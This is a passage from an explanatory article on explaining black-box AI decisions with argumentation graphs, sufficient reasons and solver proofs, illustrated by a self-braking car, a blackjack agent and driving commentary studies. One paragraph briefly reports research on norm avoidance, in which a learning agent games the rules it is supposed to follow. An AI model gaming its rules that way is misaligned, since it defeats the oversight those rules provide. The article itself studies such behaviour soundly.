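| pedestrian, barrier, short gap | {short gap} | {short gap} |
| pedestrian, no barrier, short gap | {pedestrian, short gap} | {pedestrian, no barrier} or {short gap} |
| no pedestrian, no barrier, long gap | {λ} | {no pedestrian, long gap} |

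In the first row, the graph contains only the pedestrian argument. *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes argumentation as forming a coalition of arguments that can defend a claim against its opponents. With no barrier, nothing opposes the pedestrian argument, so it needs no others to defend it. A sufficient reason has to hold against every objection that could have arisen, so it must also state that there was no barrier. A reader of the graph would have to look up such absences in the universal graph.

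Confirming a reason can take a lot of checking. If the car has 30 yes-or-no inputs, fixing "pedestrian" and "no barrier" leaves 28 free, which gives more than 268 million combinations to check. One counterexample is enough to refute the reason, but confirming it means ruling out every counterexample. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) cites a proof that the problem is co-NP-complete. No known method for solving such problems is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

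### Sufficient reasons that the black box ignores

Even a proven sufficient reason can include a fact that the black box never uses. Cooper and Amgoud show how this happens when some combinations of facts are impossible. Suppose the lead car's brake lights could only be on when the gap is short. "Lights on" would then guarantee a short gap and therefore braking, although our car's decision doesn't depend on the lights.

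The number of such reasons can be very large. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier uses only its last feature, but that feature is 1 exactly when at least about half of the others are. If there are 21 features and all are 1, any ten of the first 20 guarantee the output. The decision then has 184,757 sufficient reasons, but only the one consisting of the last feature shows how the classifier works.

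Cooper and Amgoud remove many reasons by comparing their coverage, the set of possible inputs to which a reason applies. They discard a reason if another covers all the same inputs and more. In their example, a classifier says yes if a person is a woman or is pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. "Woman" covers every case that "pregnant" covers and more, so only "woman" remains. In the same way, "short gap" would replace "lights on" if a gap could also be short with the lights off.

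But if the lights and the short gap always occurred together, they would have the same coverage and neither would replace the other. An investigator therefore has to distinguish impossible combinations from those merely missing from the file. A car can follow closely behind another whose brake lights are off, and that case would settle the question.

### Amgoud's argument-based explanations

Checking a reason only against a sample, such as the recorded decisions, takes less work. Amgoud had earlier worked with arguments about a model as a whole. *Explaining black-box classification models with arguments* (Amgoud, 2021) uses arguments for a class to show why the black box suggests it and arguments against a class to show why it does not. The paper defines several kinds of local explanation in terms of both.

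Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023), in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, bring argumentation to explanations built from a sample. An argument here is a set of facts together with an output, rather than a single fact as in ARIA. Their method has five steps:

1. Find every smallest set of facts that always goes with the same output in the sample. Each set is an argument for that output.
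2. Let two arguments attack each other if they favour different outputs and their facts could all hold at once.
3. Find the stable extensions, which are sets of arguments that do not attack one another but attack every argument outside the set.
4. Select some of these extensions, for instance those that explain the most recorded cases, and accept only the arguments that belong to all of them.
5. Explain a decision by any accepted argument for its output whose facts hold in the situation.

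Suppose the file contains two moments with a long gap. The car braked when there was a pedestrian but no barrier, and it did not brake when there was a barrier but no pedestrian. The arguments for braking are {pedestrian} and {no barrier}, and the arguments against are {no pedestrian} and {barrier}. "Pedestrian" and "barrier" could both hold, so these two arguments attack each other, and so do "no barrier" and "no pedestrian". Two of the four stable extensions explain both records, but they share no argument, so the method accepts nothing and explains neither decision.

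In a third record, there was a pedestrian, a barrier and a long gap, and the car did not brake. This refutes {pedestrian} as a reason to brake. Only one extension now explains all three records, and it contains {no barrier} for braking and {barrier} for not braking. The method returns an explanation for every record, and none of them conflict. They are still wrong, because the car does not brake on an empty road without a barrier, and it does brake when the gap is short, even with a barrier.

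Amgoud and colleagues describe the explanations from such functions as correct, but the method only guarantees that two explanations never imply different outputs for the same possible input. As the example shows, a reason can meet this condition and still be false of the black box.

### What can hold together in a sample

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier prove that if explanations are smallest sets of facts from a sample, no method can always provide both success (an explanation for every decision) and coherence (no conflicts between explanations of different outputs). Consider a car that brakes for a pedestrian, sounds its horn for an animal and drives on if it sees neither. If the sample has one record of each case, the only smallest explanation for braking is {pedestrian} and the only one for the horn is {animal}. A scene with both would satisfy both explanations, which guarantee different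 actions.

To find out how common such conflicts are, they took five datasets on incomes, diabetes, loans, Titanic passengers and reoffending, built every possible input and drew samples of different sizes. The table gives the range across the five datasets.

| Share of all possible inputs in the sample | Share of explanations without a conflict |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 to 0.02% |
| 50% | 0.04 to 3.5% |
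| 75% | 2.8 to 16.4% |
| 87.5% | 16 to 41.5% |
| 93.75% | 39 to 66.7% |

Even with a file containing half of all possible inputs, far more than any real file contains, almost every explanation conflicts with another. A conflict proves only that at least one of the two explanations is false, so we can't conclude from these figures that almost every explanation is false. Amgoud and colleagues also caution that real cases may occupy a small part of the input space, where the results could be different.

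An earlier function by Amgoud dropped every explanation involved in a conflict and explained none of the cases in these datasets. Selecting the extensions with the most arguments explained 40 to 60 per cent of the cases. Selecting the extensions that cover the most cases explained from 14 per cent of cases in the income data to 96 per cent in the reoffending data.

In their 2024 paper, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui map out the alternatives. They compare ten properties and treat two as indispensable: an explanation must consist of facts from the case, and no record in the sample may contradict it. Among the other properties are:

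- irreducibility, meaning that leaving out any fact would let in a recorded case with a different output;
- completeness, meaning that the method returns every reason that fits the sample;
- monotonicity, meaning that new records never remove an explanation.

They prove that success, coherence and irreducibility cannot all hold together, that coherence rules out completeness, and that a method with success and irreducibility cannot be monotonic. In total, they find five minimal conflicts among the ten properties and prove that there are no others.

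A dataset of 101 zoo animals, each described by 16 features, illustrates the choices. The last column of the table gives the reason an antelope is a mammal.

| Method | Explains every decision | Coherent | Irreducible | Reason for "mammal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest reasons in the sample | yes | no | yes | it gives milk |
| Argument-based selection (2023) | no | yes | yes | – |
| Only reasons that conflict with no other | yes | yes | no | 14 of its 16 features |
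| Reasons from a decision tree that matches the sample | yes | yes | no | it gives milk |

The smallest reason for classifying a crow as a bird is that it has feathers. No animal in the data both has feathers and gives milk, but a classifier would still have to label such an animal, and feathers would be a reason to call it a bird while milk would be a reason to call it a mammal. The decision tree's explanation for the crow, "feathers and no milk", avoids this conflict.

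Amgoud and colleagues recommend giving up irreducibility. They argue that the law requires an explanation for everyone and that wrong explanations are worse than long ones. But the Court of Justice of the European Union also requires an explanation to be concise and intelligible, and a list of 14 features hardly meets that requirement.

The tree gives short explanations that don't conflict, but they describe the tree rather than the black box. Amgoud and colleagues admit that the choice of tree is essentially arbitrary, because many functions match the black box on the sample and differ elsewhere. An ARIA graph that matched every record would have the same problem. Because the graph gives one verdict per input, sufficient reasons computed from it for all possible inputs would never conflict, but they could still differ from the black box's reasons.

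Working from a sample is fast. Checking a reason against m records with n attributes takes time proportional to mn, and finding a smallest reason takes time proportional to mn². For 10,000 records and 20 attributes, that is roughly 200,000 elementary steps to check a reason and 4 million to find a smallest one.

### Proof by solver

If a model's internals are available, a program can prove that a reason holds for all inputs without trying each one. It translates the model into mathematical constraints, fixes the cited facts, leaves the other inputs free and requires the output to differ from the original decision. A solver then searches for values that satisfy these constraints. If it finds some, they are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the cited facts are sufficient. To get a reason with no unnecessary facts, the program can start with all the facts and try dropping them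 one at a time.

In *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) apply this approach to linear support vector machines and neural networks. They criticise LIME, SHAP and Anchors (which produces if-then rules for single decisions) because these methods explore only part of the input space and counterexamples can refute their explanations.

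Proven reasons have often been too narrow to be useful. A reason that holds only for a patient who is exactly 180 cm tall and 56 years old is of little use for anyone else. Widening the ranges to 175 to 185 cm and ages 50 to 60 would cover many people. An earlier method widened each range in steps and checked the proof after every step. Small steps took a long time, and large ones could overshoot and leave the range too narrow.

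Rocha Filho and colleagues instead have the solver compute each limit directly, a method they call Onestep. Widening one feature's range as far as possible can leave little room for the others, so a second method, Twostep, first restricts how far some ranges can expand. On 12 datasets, the explanations from Twostep covered up to 72.6 per cent more cases than those from Onestep, and computing them took 55.65 per cent longer.

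This drawback is small given how much more general the explanation is, but the method requires access to the model. An outsider who can only query a black box has nothing to translate into constraints. For a car, the proof would also cover only the translated model. If a sensor falsely detected a pedestrian, the reason for braking could be proven even though braking was a mistake.

### Re-running one braking decision

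For a black box that accepts queries, an investigator can still test one explanation thoroughly. Suppose the car braked with a pedestrian ahead, no barrier and a long gap, and the explanation is that it braked for a pedestrian whom no barrier separated from it. The test should take place in simulation:

1. Load the software version that made the decision and replay the recorded inputs unchanged, several times. A retrained version may have different reasons. If the car does not brake every time, either the recording lacks something the car used or the car's decisions are partly random, and a single changed run would prove little.
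2. Choose the facts to change. Include the cited ones, any absent fact that would have defeated them, and a few that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
3. For each change, cut the universal graph to the new facts and write down its verdict before running the car.
4. Change one fact, run the car, compare its action with the verdict, and restore the fact before the next change.

| Change | Graph's verdict | What the opposite result would mean |
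|---|---|---|
| Remove the pedestrian | no braking | Something else was enough to make the car brake. |
| Add a barrier | no braking | The barrier does not cancel the pedestrian, at least in this situation. |
| Shorten the gap | braking | A short gap can count against braking. |
| Switch on the lead car's brake lights | braking | The lights can count against braking, and the graph lacks them. |

The last two changes can reveal only reasons against braking, since the car is already braking for the pedestrian. To find out whether the lights can also make the car brake, the investigator has to switch them on after removing the pedestrian.

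How the investigator changes a fact depends on what the car receives. In a list of facts, the investigator can replace "pedestrian = yes" with "pedestrian = no". In a camera image, removing a person also removes a shadow and may leave a blurred patch, and the car could react to either change. As a control, the investigator can edit a patch of the same size elsewhere in the original image, where it should make no difference. If the car stops braking after that edit too, the first test doesn't show that the car was braking because of the pedestrian.

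If all four predictions come true, the pedestrian and the missing barrier were both necessary for the braking in this situation. To test whether they are also sufficient, the investigator has to keep these two facts fixed and vary everything else at random. If the car brakes in all of 300 such runs, the investigator can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails to brake in less than 1 per cent of situations drawn in the same way. Emergencies may be much rarer than 1 in 100, so the investigator should deliberately include them in some of the runs.

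## Explaining the actions of game-playing and driving systems

So far we have treated the braking car as a classifier that receives one situation and returns one answer. But a car acts repeatedly, and each action changes the next situation. The reason for an action can therefore be something that happened earlier, a plan for the next few seconds or the expected reward. A table of single situations contains none of these unless someone adds them as facts.

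### Reasons outside the present moment

Suppose a pedestrian steps behind a parked van and the car brakes two seconds later, when its sensors no longer detect anyone. The recorded facts are no pedestrian, no barrier and a long gap. The file also contains many moments on empty roads with the same facts in which the car did not brake. No graph can be right about both cases, and ARIA would get the van case wrong because that adds fewer errors to the score.

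The remedy is to record a memory as a present fact, such as "pedestrian seen in the last three seconds", which can then attack λ. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a care robot that works this way. Its ten yes-or-no perceptions include whether it has reminded the patient to take a medicine, whether the patient refused, and whether the patient ignored a warning. Without these three, the moment before the reminder, when the robot should remind the patient, could look the same as the moment after the refusal, when it should give a warning.

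However, memory makes the search harder because it enlarges ARIA's attack matrix. With 20 fact nodes plus τ and λ, the matrix has 484 entries. If the file records each fact at four different moments, there are 80 fact nodes and the matrix has 6,724 entries.

Even an explanation with the right memories can leave out what an investigator wants to know. The car may have braked because the gap was short, but the gap may have been short because the car had accelerated four seconds earlier. That acceleration was a separate decision and needs its own contextual graph. Alcaraz studies a related problem called norm avoidance, in which a learning agent games the rules it is supposed to follow. His tests distinguish cases where the agent causes the exception to a rule from cases where something else does. A graph of the later moment would show a valid exception in both kinds of case.

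Expected reward is harder to turn into a fact. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and numerical reward) predict a score for each action and choose the action with the highest. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses reward decomposition, which shows how much each component of the reward contributed to a decision. For example, a car might predict the following scores:

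| Action | Collisions | Lost time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| brake | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| accelerate | −8 | 0 | −8 |

The car brakes because braking's 7-point advantage on collisions outweighs its 2-point disadvantage on lost time. This explanation uses the numbers that determined the choice, whereas an argument graph can only show which facts accompanied which choices. But it works only if the agent's score can be split into these parts, and an outsider with only a file of decisions doesn't have the scores.

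### What the blackjack graph shows

ARIA's one published test on an agent used blackjack, where the player's current cards already summarise the earlier draws. The player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. "Hit" means taking another card, "stand" means stopping, and "double" means doubling the bet, taking one more card and ending the turn. Alcaraz and colleagues trained an agent with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, or 2 and −2 after doubling. They generated 600 random states and recorded the agent's chosen action in each.

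Seven attributes described a state: the two totals, whether each was above 11, whether each side had an ace, and whether the player's total was below the dealer's. The target was "stand". From the resulting graph, Alcaraz and colleagues read off three rules:

- With 17 or more, the agent stands.
- With 16 against a dealer's 7, 8 or 10, it hits.
- With an ace, it always hits.

The graph alone does not support the second and third rules. If the target is not accepted, the graph shows only that the agent does not stand, which covers both hitting and doubling. With 16 against a 10, "hit" is a sensible guess because doubling would raise the stake on a hand that will probably lose, but that guess relies on knowledge of the game. With 11, a good player often doubles, so translating every "not stand" as "hit" would probably misdescribe the agent there. A second graph with "double" as its target could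 distinguish hitting from doubling.

The rule about aces is doubtful for another reason. Alcaraz and colleagues explain that a player with an ace can hit safely because the total cannot exceed 21. This is true while the ace counts as 11, since it can drop to 1. But an ace, a 6 and a 9 make 16 with the ace already counted as 1, and drawing a 6 would bring the total to 22. Always hitting with an ace would also mean hitting on an ace and a ten, already the best possible hand. Either the agent plays these hands badly, the graph misrepresents how it plays them, or the rule is too broad a summary of the graph. Fidelity on hands with an ace would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper reports no fidelity figure for this test.

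The second rule omits the dealer's 9. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest that the dataset may not have covered that case, which is plausible. Both totals range from 4 to 21, giving 324 possible pairs, and if the 600 states were drawn uniformly at random, about 16 per cent of those pairs would never occur.

### Braking rather than accelerating

A passenger may ask why the car braked rather than accelerated, for instance just after a traffic light turned green. The braking graph explains only why the car braked, since not braking could mean accelerating or holding the same speed. Explaining why the car didn't accelerate requires another graph with "accelerate" as its target.

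Suppose that in this second graph, λ attacks "accelerate", "below the speed limit" attacks λ, and "short gap" attacks "below the speed limit". The braking graph is unchanged. In the table, the gap is long and there is no barrier.

| Situation | Braking graph | Accelerating graph | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian, at the speed limit | yes | no | brake |
| no pedestrian, below the limit | no | yes | accelerate |
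| pedestrian, below the limit | yes | yes | contradiction |
| no pedestrian, at the limit | no | no | neither |

The last row may be correct, because the car can hold its speed, but neither graph contains a positive reason for doing so. The contradiction means that at least one graph is wrong. If the car braked, the fault is in the accelerating graph, which lacks an attack from "pedestrian" on "below the speed limit". (It also needs the attack from "barrier" on "pedestrian", or a pedestrian behind a barrier would stop the car from accelerating.)

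With that repair, the two graphs together are enough to answer the passenger's question. The car braked because an unprotected pedestrian was ahead. Being below the speed limit was a reason to accelerate, but the pedestrian's presence defeated that reason.

ARIA learns each action's graph separately, so the graphs' verdicts can conflict, and the problem grows with the number of actions. The three blackjack graphs could give eight combinations of verdicts, only three of which select exactly one action. For the care robot's six actions, only six of 64 combinations would do so.

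Liao and colleagues avoid this by comparing all the robot's actions in one framework. In each situation, a decision tree scores every action on seven duties, such as minimising harm to the patient and respecting the patient's autonomy. A principle learned from ethicists' judgements then ranks the actions. It consists of several lists of minimum differences between duty scores, and one action is preferable to another if the differences between their scores meet every minimum in at least one list. The accepted actions in the framework correspond to the robot's solutions, so an explanation can show why the robot chose one action and rejected another. But this relies on the robot's duty scores. For a black box, somebody would have to infer the preferences between actions from its recorded choices.

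### What a car would have to record

To explain a car's actions with an argument graph, the file would need at least the following:

| Record | Why the graph needs it |
|---|---|
| Objects the car's software detected | The car may have missed a pedestrian who is visible on video, or braked for a shadow. |
| Speed and gap, and how fast they were changing | A gap of 20 metres may be safe when it is growing but not when it is shrinking. |
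| Recent events | The car may have braked for a pedestrian it could no longer detect. |
| The manoeuvre planned before the action | Slowing down for a turn looks like slowing down for an obstacle. |
| Time and strength of each action | Someone has to decide how much deceleration counts as braking. |

The records should also correspond to decisions rather than to frames. At ten frames a second, a one-minute wait at a traffic light fills 600 records, as many as 20 emergency stops of three seconds each. ARIA counts errors per record, so the one wait would matter as much as all 20 emergencies. Braking also starts to change the facts after the first frame. One solution is to keep only the moment when each braking begins and a selection of moments when the car could have braked but did not.

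When a system's input is video, someone also has to identify the facts that the video shows. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps as a common explanation for agents that receive images. A saliency map is a heat map laid over the image to mark the pixels that mattered most. The reader still has to work out what those pixels represent and whether they counted for or against the action.

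People can sometimes tell from a saliency map what an agent is relying on. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a test with two agents that played Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. One agent had learned to rely on hint pixels, a misleading cue. From videos alone, 67.7 per cent of participants thought this agent mainly used the ball. With saliency maps, 67.7 per cent correctly said that it attended to the hint pixels. But the hint pixels were easy to point out because they formed a separate patch of green dots. A saliency map that highlighted a pedestrian would not show whether a car was reacting to the person, to the person's movement or to the crossing underneath.

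### Commentary learned from a driving instructor

In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) recorded a driving instructor thinking aloud as he drove through London. He usually said what he saw, then what he planned to do, and added general remarks once the car was moving steadily. He also mentioned alternatives, such as how trying to go around a bus would have left him behind another vehicle.

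Annotators labelled each road user and traffic light in the video with its location and what it was doing. A record listed what was happening in the car's own lane and the two neighbouring ones, the state of the traffic light and the car's next planned action. If a lane contained several road users, the record included only the one judged to influence the car most, based on its size and distance, so part of the explanation was settled before any program processed the data.

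The program learned a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on whether the car stops, moves on or changes lane to the left or right. To explain a prediction, it selects a representative tree from those that voted for the winning action and follows the path to that action. It then keeps the conditions with the highest SHAP scores and translates them into English. In one scene, the car stood behind another vehicle at a red light, and the program gave only the light as the reason. For an alternative, it looks for a nearby path in the tree that leads to a different action.

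The forest was trained on a random 80 per cent of 2,755 records and correctly predicted 75 per cent of the actions in the rest. Each record was a single frame, so frames from the same manoeuvre may have ended up in both sets, which would make the test easier than predicting actions in a new drive.

Two failures show why the choice of facts matters. In one scene, the car changed to the right lane, but the forest predicted that it would go straight, so the program explained that the car went straight because the light was green. ARIA's comparison with the recorded action would have blocked this explanation. In another scene, the forest predicted the action correctly, but the program explained that the car moved to the left lane because its next goal was to move to the right lane. Omeiza and colleagues attribute this to a roadside obstruction that the annotations did not include. The program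 gave this explanation an uncertainty of zero, the lowest possible value.

The planned action is a questionable fact because, in this dataset, it was what the car did a certain number of frames later. A plan reconstructed this way may only restate the outcome. For example, "the car slowed down because it was going to stop" would predict the slowing very well but explain very little about it. An investigator could instead use a plan that the car had logged in advance.

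Twenty people with UK driving licences also rated the explanations for twelve four-second videos. On average, 14 of the 20 considered the reasons for stopping fully correct, but only about two considered the reasons for changing to the right lane fully correct. The participants judged plausibility, and the driver was a human, so the study does not show whether such explanations would be faithful to an automated driving system.

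### Arguments about whether to brake

In *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, Yu and Lu (2024) use argumentation to work out what a car should be designed to do, whereas commentary describes what a driver did. Their arguments use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, so they can distinguish what the car must do from what it may do.

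In their example, an automated car with a passenger encounters a dog on the road. Braking hard could endanger the passenger. The car could also swerve into a tree, which would damage the car, or into a street lamp, which would damage public property. The arguments run as follows:

1. The passenger is a citizen whose life the car must protect, so the car must not brake hard.
2. The dog is a living being that the car must not hurt, so the car must brake hard.
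3. The safety of citizens' lives has the highest priority, so the first argument defeats the second.
4. The car must still not hurt the dog and is now permitted not to brake hard, so it must swerve.
5. It cannot hit both the tree and the lamp. The manufacturer prefers to spare public property, so the car hits the tree.

The explanation lists the norms and principles behind the accepted conclusion, so it covers the rejected alternatives and shows that the choice of the tree came from the manufacturer rather than the law.

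Every norm here was written by hand, and the result depends on how it was written. The step from "keep the passenger safe" to "do not brake hard" has no condition about speed, seat belts or what lies ahead. If the car were heading for a wall, the norm would still count against braking hard, even though that might be the passenger's best chance. Yu and Lu intend their norms to allow exceptions, but someone has to think of each one and add it.

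In the terms of Dignum and colleagues, this is a justification rather than an explanation of a black box. If a real car had braked hard for the dog, the argument could show that it broke the stated priorities, but not why it braked. A graph learned from the car's behaviour might show that "animal ahead" attacks λ and that nothing about the passenger attacks "animal ahead". An engineer could then compare the two graphs to see which consideration the car seems to lack.

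### What drivers do with an explanation

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested explanations of automatic braking on 64 students in a driving simulator. Each student drove a 12-kilometre course, on which the car braked by itself for hazards such as debris and jaywalkers. About a second before it braked, a voice gave one of three messages, or none:

- "Car is braking."
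- "Obstacle ahead."
- "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead."

Students who heard only that the car was braking drove over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the full message. Koo and colleagues think that hearing only the announcement made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully. Drivers who heard only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", did no better at staying on the road than those who heard nothing. Adding the reason therefore seems to have offset the harm done by the announcement rather than improved driving in general.

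The safety finding is also fairly weak. Koo and colleagues compared six measures, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only this one differed significantly. If the six measures were independent, a 1 per cent threshold would give about a 6 per cent chance of at least one significant difference by luck.

Drivers accepted the car more when they heard a reason, with an average score of 24.3 compared with 21.4 when they didn't. According to the paper, the full message caused the most negative feelings, perhaps because it was too much to take in while driving. This result is uncertain, because the paper defines a higher score as a better feeling but reports a higher average for the full message (15.57) than for the condition it describes as the most positive (11.75).

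The researchers had programmed both the hazards and the voice, so the messages were short and always true. The study therefore addresses what to tell a driver once the reason is known. It supports using a single phrase, such as "pedestrian ahead", during the drive.

University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* describes another driving study, in which the car explained its plan before acting, explained it afterwards, acted without explanation or asked for permission. Explanations promoted trust only if they came before the action. ARIA cannot easily explain an action in advance, because it first checks its verdict against what the black box did. However, a car could compare the verdict with the action it has chosen but not yet carried out, if its software makes this choice available.

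People do not want an explanation for every action. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) reviews a 2020 study by Shen and others in which people saw more need for explanations in near-crashes and emergencies than in ordinary driving. It also cites other research in which explanations of why the car did not do something else helped understanding the most. This is a reason to build the second graph for accelerating.

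### Whether people can read the graphs

Researchers have also tested combinations of local and global explanations on game-playing agents. The global part is often a strategy summary, a selection of important moments from the agent's play. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes that an earlier study added saliency maps to such summaries and found the maps lacking as local explanations. The paper replaced the maps with reward decomposition, and its two user studies found that both the summaries and the decomposition had significant benefits. So the value of a local explanation depends heavily on its form, and the failure of saliency maps does not show that explaining single actions is useless.

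Alcaraz and colleagues believe that argument graphs are relatively easy for people to understand, and that laypeople could analyse a graph about driving more easily than one about medicine. They tested neither claim on users. Their reading of the blackjack graph is a reason for caution, because even though they designed the method, they wrote "hit" where the graph shows only "not stand".

A good test would measure what people can correctly infer from a graph, because a reader can be satisfied with a graph and still misread it. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) describes a suitable design for a Pacman game. Participants see important moments from several agents' play, with or without explanations. They select the objects that matter most to each agent's strategy, and then, given a goal, choose the agent they would want to play for them.

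For the braking car, researchers could show one group the contextual graph, a second group the sentence made from it, and a third only the car's action. All three groups would predict what the car does when a barrier appears or the gap becomes short. Some questions should be about accelerating, to find out how many participants take "does not brake" to mean "speeds up".
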